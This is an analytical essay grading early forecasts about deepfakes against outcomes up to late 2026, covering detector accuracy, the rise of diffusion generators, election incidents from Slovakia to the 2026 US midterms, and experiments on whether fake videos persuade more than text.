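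Scores have risen a great deal since then on the standard collections and hardly at all on unfamiliar fakes. Researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real clip:

AUC = P(score of fake > score of real)

A perfect detector scores 100% and random guessing scores 50%. One detector that *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) surveys has an AUC of around 99% on two laboratory collections and 80–81% on WildDeepfake, which was gathered from the internet. Scores fall further on newer material. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC on deepfakes shared on social media in 2024, enough to reduce a near-perfect detector to guessing. No commercial system in that test reached 90% accuracy.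 In *DF26* (2026), two detectors that scored 94.3% and 92.3% on an established collection scored 49.8% and 63.1% on clips from recent generators.

These detectors fail because they learn to recognize traces left by particular tools. At the National Academies workshop, whose proceedings are the other *Deep Fakes*, Jay Stokes described a 2018 discovery that people in deepfakes rarely blinked. He predicted that forgers would fix this once they knew, and they did. Another speaker, Delip Rao, warned against assuming that any detector would work on all deepfakes, and reported that his own did worse on compressed files. Later tests supported both warnings. Richings and colleagues trained a detector that caught 98.7% of the fakes in one version of DeepSpeak but 64.2% of those in the next, which came from tools about six months newer. When Liang and colleagues simulated what happens to clips as people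 share them on social media, their specially trained models went from catching 46.0% of the fakes to catching 1.4%.

*What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites evidence that much of the apparent progress in detection comes from detectors picking up incidental features of a dataset and learning little about forgery. Results for audio look better. In Müller and Choong's study, an in-house detector was 94.5% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 83.7% on one of the newer families of voice model. They warn that such detectors often fail on speech from systems that were not in their training data.

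Even so, Li's forecast that fakes would defeat the best possible algorithm had not come true by December 2026. A fake that fools one detector is not necessarily perfect, because a better detector may catch it. When Richings and colleagues trained their model on the 2025 fakes, it achieved an AUC of 99.8% on other clips from the same tools. Li's forecast would have been roughly right, though some years late, if he had spoken only of human viewers.

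Farid's forecast covers decades, so nobody can fully judge it until the late 2030s at the earliest, but it has held up for its first eight years. Its word "conclusively" sets a high standard. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of real clips and 90% of fakes, and one clip in 100 is fake. Out of 10,000 clips, it will flag 90 of the 100 fakes and 990 of the 9,900 real ones, so only one flag in 12 is correct.

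Farid is more confident about careful examination by an expert. In 2019 he and Li were working on a method that "assumes that deepfakes will be perfect", as Li told a conference covered by Futurism. By 2026 Farid was checking a speaker's mannerisms and vocal inflections, and sometimes the faint changes in skin colour that come with a heartbeat. According to the UCLA Faculty Association's extract, he still believed he could solve almost any case, but not fast enough: "Within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over." The 2018 quotation is about accuracy and doesn't mention speed.

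### What the forecasts left out

The forecasters expected existing technology, above all GANs, to improve. Brundage and colleagues illustrated progress with a row of GAN-generated faces from 2014 to 2017, each more lifelike than the last. Chesney and Citron thought that the growing sophistication of GANs was "sure to lead to" more convincing deepfakes. Deepfakes did become more convincing, but much of the later progress came from diffusion, a different method.

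A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, the software takes a picture x and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

When a is close to 1 the picture is almost clean, and when a is close to 0 it is almost pure static. The network receives the noisy version, often with a caption, and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from static and repeatedly removes a little of the estimated noise, guided by the user's description. Video models do this for many frames together. Meta's Make-A-Video and Google's Imagen Video, which turned written descriptions into short clips, both appeared in 2022, inside the five-year window. Veo 3 later added matching sound and lip-synced speech, as Sarfraz and colleagues recount.

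This is why forgers now need far fewer photographs. A developer trains one large model on a huge stock of footage, and the forger only supplies a picture or a sentence. The change also let people fake events with nobody famous in them, as well as a known person's face. It made detection harder too, because detectors built for GAN images often fail on diffusion images, as Richings and colleagues note.

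The forecasters also tended to treat sound and picture as one problem. CNAS set a single date for "the untrained ear and eye". At the National Academies workshop, Stokes expected that people would soon be able to upload some recordings and get a model of anyone's voice. Rao, however, thought the ear was easier to fool than the eye. The pooled experiments don't support his ranking, since people judged audio slightly more accurately than video, though the intervals overlap. His ranking fits live use better. By January 2024 a cheap subscription was enough to produce a convincing imitation of Biden's voice for a phone call. Replacing a face during a video call is harder, because the software has to follow every movement and can't redo a bad frame.

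Brundage and colleagues had put live video impersonation last, writing that chatbots might "perhaps eventually" pass as another person in a video chat. By 2024, live face-swapping software was good enough for DeepSpeak to include it, and in 2026 Farid described North Korean operatives using AI to impersonate Americans on Zoom in real time. It is hard to say how far live video lagged behind voice, because the experiments in the table all used recorded clips. On a live call, a person can't replay a suspicious moment but can ask the caller a question.

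## Elections: did the predicted fake videos appear?

Chesney and Citron's prediction that a fake was "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later" depends on timing. The forger has to release the fake too late for anyone to expose it, but early enough to spread and change votes. A clip released an hour before the polls close is almost impossible to rebut in time, but hardly anyone will see it.

### What the forecasters committed themselves to

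Much less had to happen for most of the other warnings from 2018–2020 to come true. In January 2019 Dan Coats told the Senate that America's adversaries "probably will attempt to use deep fakes or similar machine-learning technologies" in influence campaigns against the United States and its allies. Under the intelligence agencies' standards, "probably" means a chance of roughly 55% to 80%, which makes this one of the few official warnings with even an approximate probability. Adam Schiff, who then chaired the House Intelligence Committee, opened a hearing on deepfakes that June by urging social media companies to write rules immediately rather than in 2021, "after viral deepfakes have polluted the 2020 elections". That September, Paul Barrett told the same companies to expect fake videos of the candidates.

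Coats's prediction would be correct if a foreign government merely tried to use deepfakes. Barrett's required fake videos of candidates to appear, Schiff's required them to spread, and Chesney and Citron's required one to change who won.

The sceptics also differed in how much they claimed. The security firm Nisos doubted only that propagandists would use deepfakes widely in the near term, while Tim Hwang thought the threat might never become significant. Paris and Donovan's report on cheap fakes was more an argument about priorities than a forecast, because it focused on the political damage people were already doing without AI.

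### 2018 and 2020

No damaging deepfake appeared in the 2018 midterms, and Hwang won his bet. None appeared in the 2020 presidential election either, although most of the warnings were about that election.

The misleading videos that did spread were "cheap fakes", made with simple editing rather than neural networks. In May 2019 somebody slowed down footage of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, to make her sound drunk, and the video drew millions of views. In March 2020 a White House aide posted a clip of Joe Biden that stopped partway through a sentence, making him appear to endorse Donald Trump.

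Coats's forecast was more accurate than the others. In September 2020 Facebook removed a small group of accounts that it linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. The operators had invented a news site, Peace Data, and given its non-existent editors AI-generated portraits. The portraits didn't show real people, so they weren't deepfakes, but they fit his forecast because it also included "similar machine-learning technologies".

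The American warnings had mostly ignored the possibility that parties would make deepfakes of their own politicians. An early example came before the Delhi election of February 2020, when the Bharatiya Janata Party released deepfakes of its local leader, Manoj Tiwari, in which he appeared to address voters in languages he had not used in the original recording. This was close to the dubbing that Face2Face had proposed in 2016.

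### Slovakia and New Hampshire

The first serious candidate for a deepfake that tipped an election was a sound recording that spread in Slovakia in late September 2023, two days before a parliamentary election. In it, Michal Šimečka, who led the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Both denied having the conversation. Raza notes that the recording came out during the pre-election media silence required by Slovak law, which made it harder to rebut. Šimečka's party then won about 18% of the vote, losing to Robert Fico's party, Smer, which won about 23%.

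The timing is exactly what Chesney and Citron described. The recording may have affected the result, but nobody has shown that it did. Nobody had interviewed the same voters before and after they heard it, so nobody knows how many changed their minds. To deprive Šimečka of first place by making his supporters stay at home, it would have had to reduce his vote share by about five points in two days, more than a fifth of the support he would otherwise have had. Half that loss would have been enough if they all switched to Smer, but few liberal voters were likely to go straight to Fico. In the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in 2024, Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik questioned the claim that a deepfake had swung the election, and pointed to other things that had made Slovak voters receptive to pro-Russian disinformation.

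The second case, in January 2024, also used audio and also came two days before a vote. A robocall with a clone of Biden's voice told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Biden won easily, although his name wasn't on the ballot and his supporters had to write it in. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, said he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned AI-generated voices in robocalls within days, according to *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024).

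The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that AI mattered much to the call. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they note that Kramer used a fixed recording, which a human impersonator could have made about as easily. They add that the trick works only on people who believe the president is personally calling to discourage voting. This is a little too strong, since a listener could take the call for an ordinary recorded message from Biden's campaign and still be fooled.

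### Counting the fakes of 2024

So many countries voted in 2024 that people had expected the flood then, if it was ever going to come. Several groups kept count.

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases that WIRED had collected from that year's elections around the world. They classed a case as deceptive if its maker seemed to want people to believe something false. Half of the cases, 39, were not deceptive. These included parodies, chatbots that gave wrong answers to honest questions, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. The other 39 were four financial scams that used politicians' likenesses and 35 attempts at political deception.

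They then estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI, for example by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor, and never arrived at more than a few hundred dollars. One video in WIRED's collection turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI. The two had earlier predicted that AI would not cause a wave of political misinformation, so they were assessing their own forecast, and deciding what somebody intended involves judgement. The cost estimates are harder to dismiss. If a forger could have had much the same thing for $300, a cheaper tool does not remove the main obstacle, which is getting people to see the fake and believe it.

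Other totals are higher. The German Marshall Fund listed 133 deepfakes related to the 2024 elections, though it began collecting in September 2023. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body based in Switzerland, counted 215 incidents involving generative AI. The largest total is almost three times the smallest, which reflects how loosely people define an incident. None of the totals includes what people send each other privately. A trader in a Jaipur bazaar told NPR (2024) that his friends had forwarded him AI-generated memes about the Indian election. Those memes are unlikely to be in any database.

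The most careful count, *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (2026), covers only the United States. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues gathered 414 items from a database of political deepfakes, from fact-checkers and from news alerts. They discarded 183, mostly because the items fell outside the study period of May to December 2024 or were no longer online. Of the remaining 231, 169 were still images, 38 were videos and 24 were audio clips. Trump appeared in 111 and Kamala Harris in 79.

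The dates are this study's most useful evidence for judging the warnings, and they don't match Chesney and Citron's scenario, in which fakes would be concentrated in the last days before 5 November. Only six days, all between 14 and 20 August, had a statistically significant surge, and they account for 149 of the 231 items. Most days in the period had no items. Postiglione and colleagues connect the surge with the Democratic convention that followed, but a new image generator with few restrictions may explain it better. Elon Musk's company xAI released it to paying users of the social network X on 13 August, and still images make up nearly three-quarters of the collection.

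A few American fakes did spread widely. In July 2024 Musk reposted a mock campaign ad in which a clone of Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". The ad's maker had labelled it a parody, but Musk did not, and his post drew more than 100 million views. In October, less than three weeks before the vote, a video circulated in which a man claimed that Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, had abused him as a student. He claimed to be a real former student, who told The Washington Post that he was not the person in the video. The clip drew millions of views on X. Researchers judged that the forgers had probably used AI, and US intelligence officials blamed Russia.

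The Walz video is what Coats had forecast, this time with a real person's likeness. It also nearly meets the terms of the wager between Crootof and Hwang, which required 2 million views before a debunking. Crootof's side was probably right that such a video would appear, but expected it almost six years too early.

Cheap fakes were still far more common than deepfakes. The News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, found them seven times as often as AI-made content among the falsehoods it collected about the US election. In India, one fact-checking organisation reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1. These ratios, which Kapoor and Narayanan collected, depend on what fact-checkers choose to check, and fact-checkers might miss a good deepfake. But such a bias would have to be enormous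 to reverse a ratio of 20 to 1.

An example from India shows why old methods were enough for forgers. The opposition leader Rahul Gandhi had said that Narendra Modi would not win, and somebody cut the word "not" from the video. The footage and the voice were still Gandhi's own, so no deepfake detector would have found anything synthetic.

According to Raza, there is no documented case of a deepfake video deciding the result of a 2024 election. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* describes a general consensus that AI was not widely used to deceive voters in the US general election, but acknowledges that researchers had only partial evidence. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential vote because of online manipulation, but its concerns were coordinated promotion on TikTok and undeclared campaign money, not deepfakes.

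### A late video in Ireland

The video that best matches the original scenario appeared in October 2025, a few days before Ireland's presidential election. A fake news bulletin in the style of the national broadcaster, RTÉ, showed the front-runner, Catherine Connolly, announcing that she was pulling out of the race. The video was realistic, and it gave anyone who believed it a reason not to vote for her.

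Connolly complained at once, Meta took the video down, and she won with about 63% of the vote. Her lead was so large that the fake would have had to deceive a great many voters to change the result. Changing the winner is hard because even a well-made, well-timed fake can do it only in a close race, and a forger has to guess in advance which races will be close.

### How American campaigns took up deepfakes

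In the United States, political campaigns went from fearing deepfakes to buying them. In November 2025 Mike Collins, a Republican Senate candidate in Georgia, released a deepfake of the sitting Democratic senator, Jon Ossoff. By spring 2026, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republicans were saying that AI-made ads were cheaper and easier to make than ordinary ones. Some operatives worried that a deepfake would annoy voters or make the campaign behind it look dishonest. In the Texas primaries, The Texas Tribune (2026) found candidates using AI to mock their opponents and dramatise their attacks.

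The best figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. As it explains in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project looks for ads that carry an AI disclaimer, follows up reports in the news media and from the tracking firm AdImpact, and has its own staff flag suspicious visuals. AdImpact supplies the spending estimates. The running total rose quickly:

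| Count | AI-made or AI-enhanced ads | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Late May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| To 11 October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million |

After the 2026 midterms, the reported total that campaigns had spent promoting AI-generated ads was $187 million. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) takes this figure from the journalism institute Poynter and says it is more than 3,000 times the amount for 2024.

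The growth since 2024 is certainly very large, but the multiple of 3,000 could easily be too high by a factor of 20. It relies on a 2024-cycle figure of less than $50,000, which is what the Wesleyan researchers "identified", according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). In May 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) called the tracking of AI ads "a new line of analysis", so it's doubtful that anyone had searched the 2024 ads as hard. The reported spending on a single ad exceeds the 2024 figure. In July 2023 a group supporting Ron DeSantis for president made a television ad for Iowa with an AI imitation of Trump's voice, and Politico reported that the group was spending at least $1 million on it.

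The total also covers much more than deepfakes. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) explains that the AI in an ad may be anything from a stock shot of a handshake to a candidate's likeness. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the project, told Rogelberg that Wesleyan had found almost no such spending in the previous cycle. The $137 million is modest by the standards of American campaigns. Advertisers spent $463 million on Senate races alone in the two weeks to 11 October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). But the researchers are sure that their total leaves out some ads, because AI is often hard to spot and no federal rule makes campaigns declare it.

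Republican advertisers paid for 81% of the 220 ads and accounted for 88% of the spending. Ridout thinks this is because Republican leaders have praised AI, so their voters are less likely to object to it. Habit probably played a part too. In a survey of political consultants that Greenwood cites, 83% used AI tools at work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use them daily.

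Only 27% of the ads carried a disclaimer. In the September figures, 69% of ads but 78% of spending had no disclaimer, which suggests that the unlabelled ads had larger budgets on average. Whether an ad is labelled seems to depend partly on state law. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes a series of unlabelled deepfakes of Ossoff having beauty treatments, which ran in Georgia, where the law requires no label. A Michigan ad showed the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11", and disclosed its use of AI both on screen and aloud.

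Many of these ads were not meant to pass as real footage. One showed the Tooth Fairy complaining that she could no longer afford to work in New York. In another, a fake Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, said that AI had made the ad. An outside group's ad showed a fake James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" in a dress. That ad drew millions of views, according to *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026).

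The most notorious ad was also about Talarico. In early September the campaign of his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, released a video in which an AI-generated Talarico scribbles in a Bible with a crayon and says, "In the beginning God was non-binary". Talarico had spoken about God and gender before, but the monologue was made up. He replied that the Paxton campaign was "lying about a candidate in this race" and said that, as a state legislator, he had tried to ban such videos.

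Paxton probably spent little on showing the ad. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026), the race attracted more than $112 million between 8 and 27 September, but he spent almost nothing on advertising in that time apart from about $800,000 in coordination with his party. So the ad became famous largely because people shared it and journalists wrote about it.

Talarico won, though Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, calls him one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. Javaid also reports that Republican strategists, after heavy losses, thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. The headline's claim that the ads didn't sway voters is stronger than an election result can justify, because an ad can lose a candidate votes without losing him the election. The result does show that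 the many deepfakes of Talarico weren't enough to defeat him.

### How far this fits the prediction

The Paxton ad was much like the videos that Brundage and colleagues had imagined in 2018. Most AI ads carried no label, and broadcasters had little power to intervene because federal law forbids them to censor a candidate's own ads.

But the warnings were about secret forgeries, and the people behind the 2026 videos identified themselves. American political ads generally have to name whoever paid for them, so viewers could see that the source was an opponent. The Paxton video also came out eight weeks before polling day, which left Talarico plenty of time to reply. Late release and a hidden source were supposed to make a fake so dangerous because voters would lack their usual reasons for doubt. Without them, a deepfake is much closer to an ordinary attack ad that distorts an opponent's views.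 Ridout still sees a danger, since people who recognise an ad as AI-generated may absorb its false claim anyway.

The forecasts therefore deserve quite different grades:

| Forecast | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coats, 2019: adversaries will probably try deepfakes or similar tools | Borne out | AI portraits in 2020; the Walz video in 2024 |
| Barrett, 2019: fake videos of candidates in the 2020 race | Borne out late | Common by 2026 |
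| Schiff, 2019: viral deepfakes will pollute 2020 unless companies act | Cannot be graded | The companies did act |
| Crootof, 2018: a fake about a candidate passes 2 million views before a debunking | Borne out late | The Walz video, if AI made it |
| Chesney and Citron: a fake is bound to tip an election | Cannot be graded | No deadline; no documented case by December 2026 |
| Nisos, 2019: no widespread use in the near term, including 2020 | Borne out | None appeared in 2020 |
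| Hwang, 2018: deepfakes may never be a significant threat | Cannot be graded | "May never" rules nothing out |
| Paris and Donovan, 2019: cheap fakes already do the damage | Borne out through 2024 | Ratios of 7 to 1 and higher |

Chesney and Citron's prediction that a fake could tip an election shouldn't be marked "not borne out", because a fake that moved half a percent of voters in a very close race might leave no trace. Most of the famous fakes released late in a campaign appeared in races that weren't close, and Slovakia is the only well-known case in which a fake arguably changed the result.

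The sceptics were right about 2020, but their reasons have held up less well. Russell Brandom expected platforms' filters to deter propagandists, but a campaign that publishes a deepfake under its own name isn't trying to avoid detection. Kapoor and Narayanan asked whether better technology would eventually make AI disinformation more effective and answered, "We don't think so." The use of AI grew enormously within the next two years, but their claim was about its effects, and nothing in the midterms contradicts it.

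### Whether the warnings prevented the fakes

The warnings may have helped prevent the deepfakes they predicted. Barrett's report urged social media companies to detect and remove deepfakes before the 2020 election. Facebook banned most deceptive deepfakes in January 2020, and Twitter announced its own rules a month later. Texas and California had passed laws against election deepfakes in 2019. Meneses argues that the alarm produced four conditions that kept malicious deepfakes out of the 2020 race: more active platforms, new laws, a more alert public, and the difficulty of obtaining the technology.

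The last item on that list doesn't belong there, because if deepfakes were still too hard to make, no warning was needed to stop forgers. No damaging deepfake appeared in the 2018 midterms either, before there were any state laws on election deepfakes or platform rules written for them, and whatever prevented one then could also have prevented one in 2020.

Raza's account of 2024 weakens another version of the argument, that technical preparation protected elections. With few exceptions, journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users exposed that year's fakes, and the detection software that researchers had spent years building played little part. This doesn't weaken the claim about public awareness. People who have heard of deepfakes may well be quicker to expose one, as Connolly's supporters were in Ireland.

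Cheap fakes are harder to interpret. Facebook's 2020 ban covered AI-made video but not the slowed-down Pelosi clip, so a forger who feared the ban could use older methods. Deterrence may therefore partly explain the high ratios of cheap fakes to deepfakes. But the ratios would also be high if forgers had never cared about the ban and just used whatever was quickest, as Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates suggest. Voters faced deception either way, so the warnings would deserve credit only for changing the technique.

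The best evidence for deterrence comes from New Hampshire. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million and outlawed the method almost immediately, and no later AI robocall drew comparable attention in the 2024 campaign. But rules against deceptive robocalls existed long before voice cloning, and the FCC enforces them whether or not the caller used AI. And in June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of the criminal charges.

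The midterms are the strongest evidence against the idea that laws held the fakes back. Tuquero counted 16 states that enacted legislation on AI around the 2024 election. By October 2026, according to Solender, four states prohibited some uses of deepfakes in political ads and 27 more required disclosure. Deepfake ads multiplied over the same two years. Since most of these laws require only a label, they may have worked as written in a state like Michigan without reducing the number of deepfakes.

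Texas's 2019 deepfake law followed the warnings too closely. Legislators had last-minute fakes in mind, so they made it a crime to publish a deceptive deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) covered the Paxton ad on 9 September, almost four weeks before that period began.

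## Elections: do fake videos persuade voters more than other falsehoods?

People have long told lies about candidates in print, so a warning about deepfakes in particular needs a reason why a lie on video would do more damage than the same lie in a headline. Chesney and Citron gave several reasons. Since 2020, researchers have tested the most important one by showing people the same invented scandal in different formats.

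### Why video seemed special

In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron expected deepfakes to make old kinds of lies worse because the fakes have "inherent credibility" and hide the liar's role in making them. Voters can discount a rival's claim that a candidate took a bribe, but if they seem to see the candidate taking the money, there is no accuser to doubt. Psychologists have a similar idea, the realism heuristic, that people trust pictures and sound more than text because pictures and sound are closer to everyday experience.

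The rest of the argument is about how fakes spread. People often pass on what others seem to have established, and each repetition makes the claim look better supported. Chesney and Citron call this an information cascade. People also like to share negative and new information. Chesney and Citron cite a study of 126,000 news stories on Twitter, which found that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than accurate ones, and that bots were not the cause. People also hear mostly from those who agree with them, so a correction seldom reaches anyone who saw the original falsehood.

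But all of these would help any lie spread. The Twitter study covered news stories in general, and a written rumour can be as new and as nasty as a video. Only the point about credibility gives a reason to fear a deepfake more than a made-up quotation.

### The same scandal as video, sound and text

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested this question in autumn 2020 with two survey experiments on 5,724 Americans. They hired a professional impersonator of Senator Elizabeth Warren to act out invented scandals, modelled on remarks that real politicians had made near a live microphone, and turned the footage into deepfakes. Respondents scrolled through a feed of real stories about the Democratic primary. For some groups, the feed also contained the scandal as a deepfake, an audio clip, a text headline or an openly comic skit. For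 the others, it contained a real attack ad or nothing extra.

The deepfake deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the headline 42%, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024). The preprint's figures, as reported by Nieman Lab, were 47% for video, 48% for audio, 43% for text and 30% for the skit. Three in ten people took the skit, an open impersonation, for the real thing, so some of the apparent deception in the other groups was probably inattention.

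The effect on people's opinion of Warren is less clear. In the preprint, the deepfake lowered her rating on a 100-point scale by 4.53 points compared with no exposure. It did 2.94 points more damage than the headline and 2.64 more than the audio, but neither gap was statistically significant. The formats may still have differed, since the preprint's figures are compatible with a gap between video and text of anywhere from zero to about six points. The deepfake also did not do significantly more damage than the attack ad, a format campaigns have used for decades.

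In an experiment with 2,085 people, *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found that fake videos about a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation and made people less willing to vote for the politician, while text-only fakes did not. The videos had these effects whether they were made with AI or ordinary editing. The result therefore supports Chesney and Citron's belief in the power of video, but gives no reason to fear deepfakes more than fakes made with ordinary editing. Other experiments have found re-edited footage no more credible than text, so even video's advantage over text is uncertain.

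A third comparison comes from Ireland. For *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) had an undergraduate with no special training make the most convincing fakes he could of two politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald. They then tested the fakes on 443 people. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6% of those who read the invented story as plain text later said they remembered the event, compared with 14% of those given audio or video deepfakes and 25% of those given a better deepfake that the student made with a paid service.

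Remembering the story did not reliably change votes. Some of the fakes reduced people's stated willingness to vote for Harris, and the audio version did so more than the better video. None affected support for McDonald. Murphy and colleagues concluded that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than simple text.

Fake videos have proved little or no more believable than other falsehoods. They may have a stronger effect on memory and do more damage to reputations, but the results of the three studies conflict.

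### Damage without belief

In their second experiment, Barari and colleagues asked the same respondents to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. More people spotted the more sensational fakes. A clip of Donald Trump announcing his resignation was correctly identified by 89% of respondents, compared with 21% for a clip of Hillary Clinton making a mild point about her opponent's tax plan. Christopher Lucas, one of the researchers, concluded that the more controversial a fake is, the less credible and less dangerous it becomes.

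*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment that suggests a fake can hurt its target without being believed. In 2021 Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults three times within a week. Some watched a genuine political address, while others watched a deepfake of either Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters or Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants.

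Viewers found the fakes far less believable than the genuine videos, but still thought worse of the politicians afterwards. Fact-checks made people even less likely to believe the videos but did not restore their opinion of the politicians, so it is hard to attribute the whole drop to the minority who believed the fakes. Dan, however, found that fact-checks did reduce the harm. Most of the effect had gone by the end of the week, so a forger would have to release such a fake shortly before the vote.

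An earlier Dutch experiment also found modest damage. In October 2019, Dobber, Metoui and colleagues showed 278 people either a few seconds of a real television interview with a leading Christian Democrat or a deepfake of it in which he joked about the crucifixion (*Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, 2020). In the tables published with the paper, his average rating was 4.31 among those who saw the fake and 4.62 among those who saw the original, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations.

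Dobber and colleagues tested whether microtargeting, or aiming a message at the people most likely to respond to it, would make the fake more powerful. They expected the joke to offend Christians most. But among Christians who prayed at least once a week, the ratings were 4.57 and 4.75, a difference that could be due to chance. Only devout Christians who had also voted for the politician's party showed a large gap, 4.72 against 5.43. That group was small, and the p-value of 0.04 seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

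Neither Dutch team included a text version, so their results show that a fake video can hurt a politician, but not whether it hurts more than a false quotation would.

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick ran the first experiment on whether political deepfakes deceive people. They showed 2,005 people in Britain one of three versions of the Obama video with Jordan Peele's voice: the four-second insult to Trump, a 26-second extract, or the whole video, which reveals that Peele is speaking. They asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name. They report in Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here* that people who saw the deceptive extracts were no more likely to say yes than those who saw the whole video, but were much more likely to be unsure. People who were unsure trusted news on social media less.

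This experiment is weak evidence about persuasion. Every participant saw some version of the video, so the results don't show how many would have said yes without seeing it. The word "ever" in the question also encouraged people to guess what Obama might have said in private.

### Newer fakes and labelled ads

Several of these studies appeared in 2025 or 2026 but used fakes made in 2020 or 2021. A newer test comes from Utah Valley University. In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) asked 632 Americans how they would vote on an invented ballot measure about housing assistance, showed each person a real or synthetic video for or against it, and then asked again. The real and synthetic videos changed opinions by similar amounts. Of those who saw a deepfake, 58.7% thought it was real and 16.4% recognised it as fake. People who called themselves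 extremely familiar with deepfakes did no better than people who knew nothing about them.

KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026) repeats the researchers' main conclusion in its headline, but the study's design doesn't support such an alarming claim. According to TechBuzz News (2026), the team filmed two researchers reading the same script and put one's face and voice onto the other. Viewers therefore heard the same argument from a stranger in both cases, and had little reason to find the synthetic version less persuasive. Neither version showed a known politician saying something shocking. Amacher and colleagues also measured how much each person's opinion changed, but not in which direction, so somebody who turned against the measure after watching a video in favour of it counted as influenced.

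The Utah team used cheap and open-source software on an old laptop, so even its experiment did not test the best generators of 2026. None of these experiments compared a fake from such a generator with the same lie in text. The early finding that video is no more believable than text therefore still stands, but nobody has tested it very hard. Murphy and colleagues' results suggest that quality matters, since the better fake produced more false memories. But people may have doubted the Warren videos mainly because the scandals seemed out of character, which sharper footage wouldn't change.

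There is even less evidence about the real AI attack ads of 2026. Strategists and other experts told The Express Tribune (2026) that the ads appeared to be effective, but that was opinion, and some of the strategists may have sold ads for a living.

Researchers have done more work on labels. In an online experiment, Scott Brennen of New York University and his team showed about a thousand people ads for fictional candidates, some with a notice that the ad used AI (Marketplace, *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows*, 2024). People who saw the notice found the candidate behind the ad less trustworthy and less appealing (Engadget, *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*). With attack ads, the label hurt the attacker more than the target.

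A foundation run by American political consultants found that an AI label raised mistrust even when the ad contained no AI material, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Consultants have an interest in fewer disclaimers, but the finding is consistent with the university study. The two studies give campaigns a good reason to omit the label where the law allows.

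A label may do less to weaken the message itself. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The arguments moved opinion by almost ten percentage points, whether or not they were labeled as written by AI. The difference is probably because a policy argument has no candidate for readers to punish.

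### Demand and distribution

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they don't expect better fakes to change elections much. AI makes a falsehood easier to produce, but it doesn't make people look at it. The people who do look mostly want claims that fit what they already think and don't examine them closely, so a crude clip is enough. Opponents will reject the same claim however realistic the clip is. Additional fakes therefore compete for the attention of a small group of partisans who already consume a lot of misinformation.

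This argument explains well why cheap fakes were common in 2024, but it has two weak points. First, distribution is a bottleneck for an unknown forger but not for a party or a politician with millions of followers. In 2026 the official Senate Republicans account on X posted a deepfake of James Talarico reading out his old tweets. Second, production costs may matter more than Kapoor and Narayanan allow. *Generative Propaganda* reports that people who make political AI content gain efficiency from it and find it helps them evade detection.

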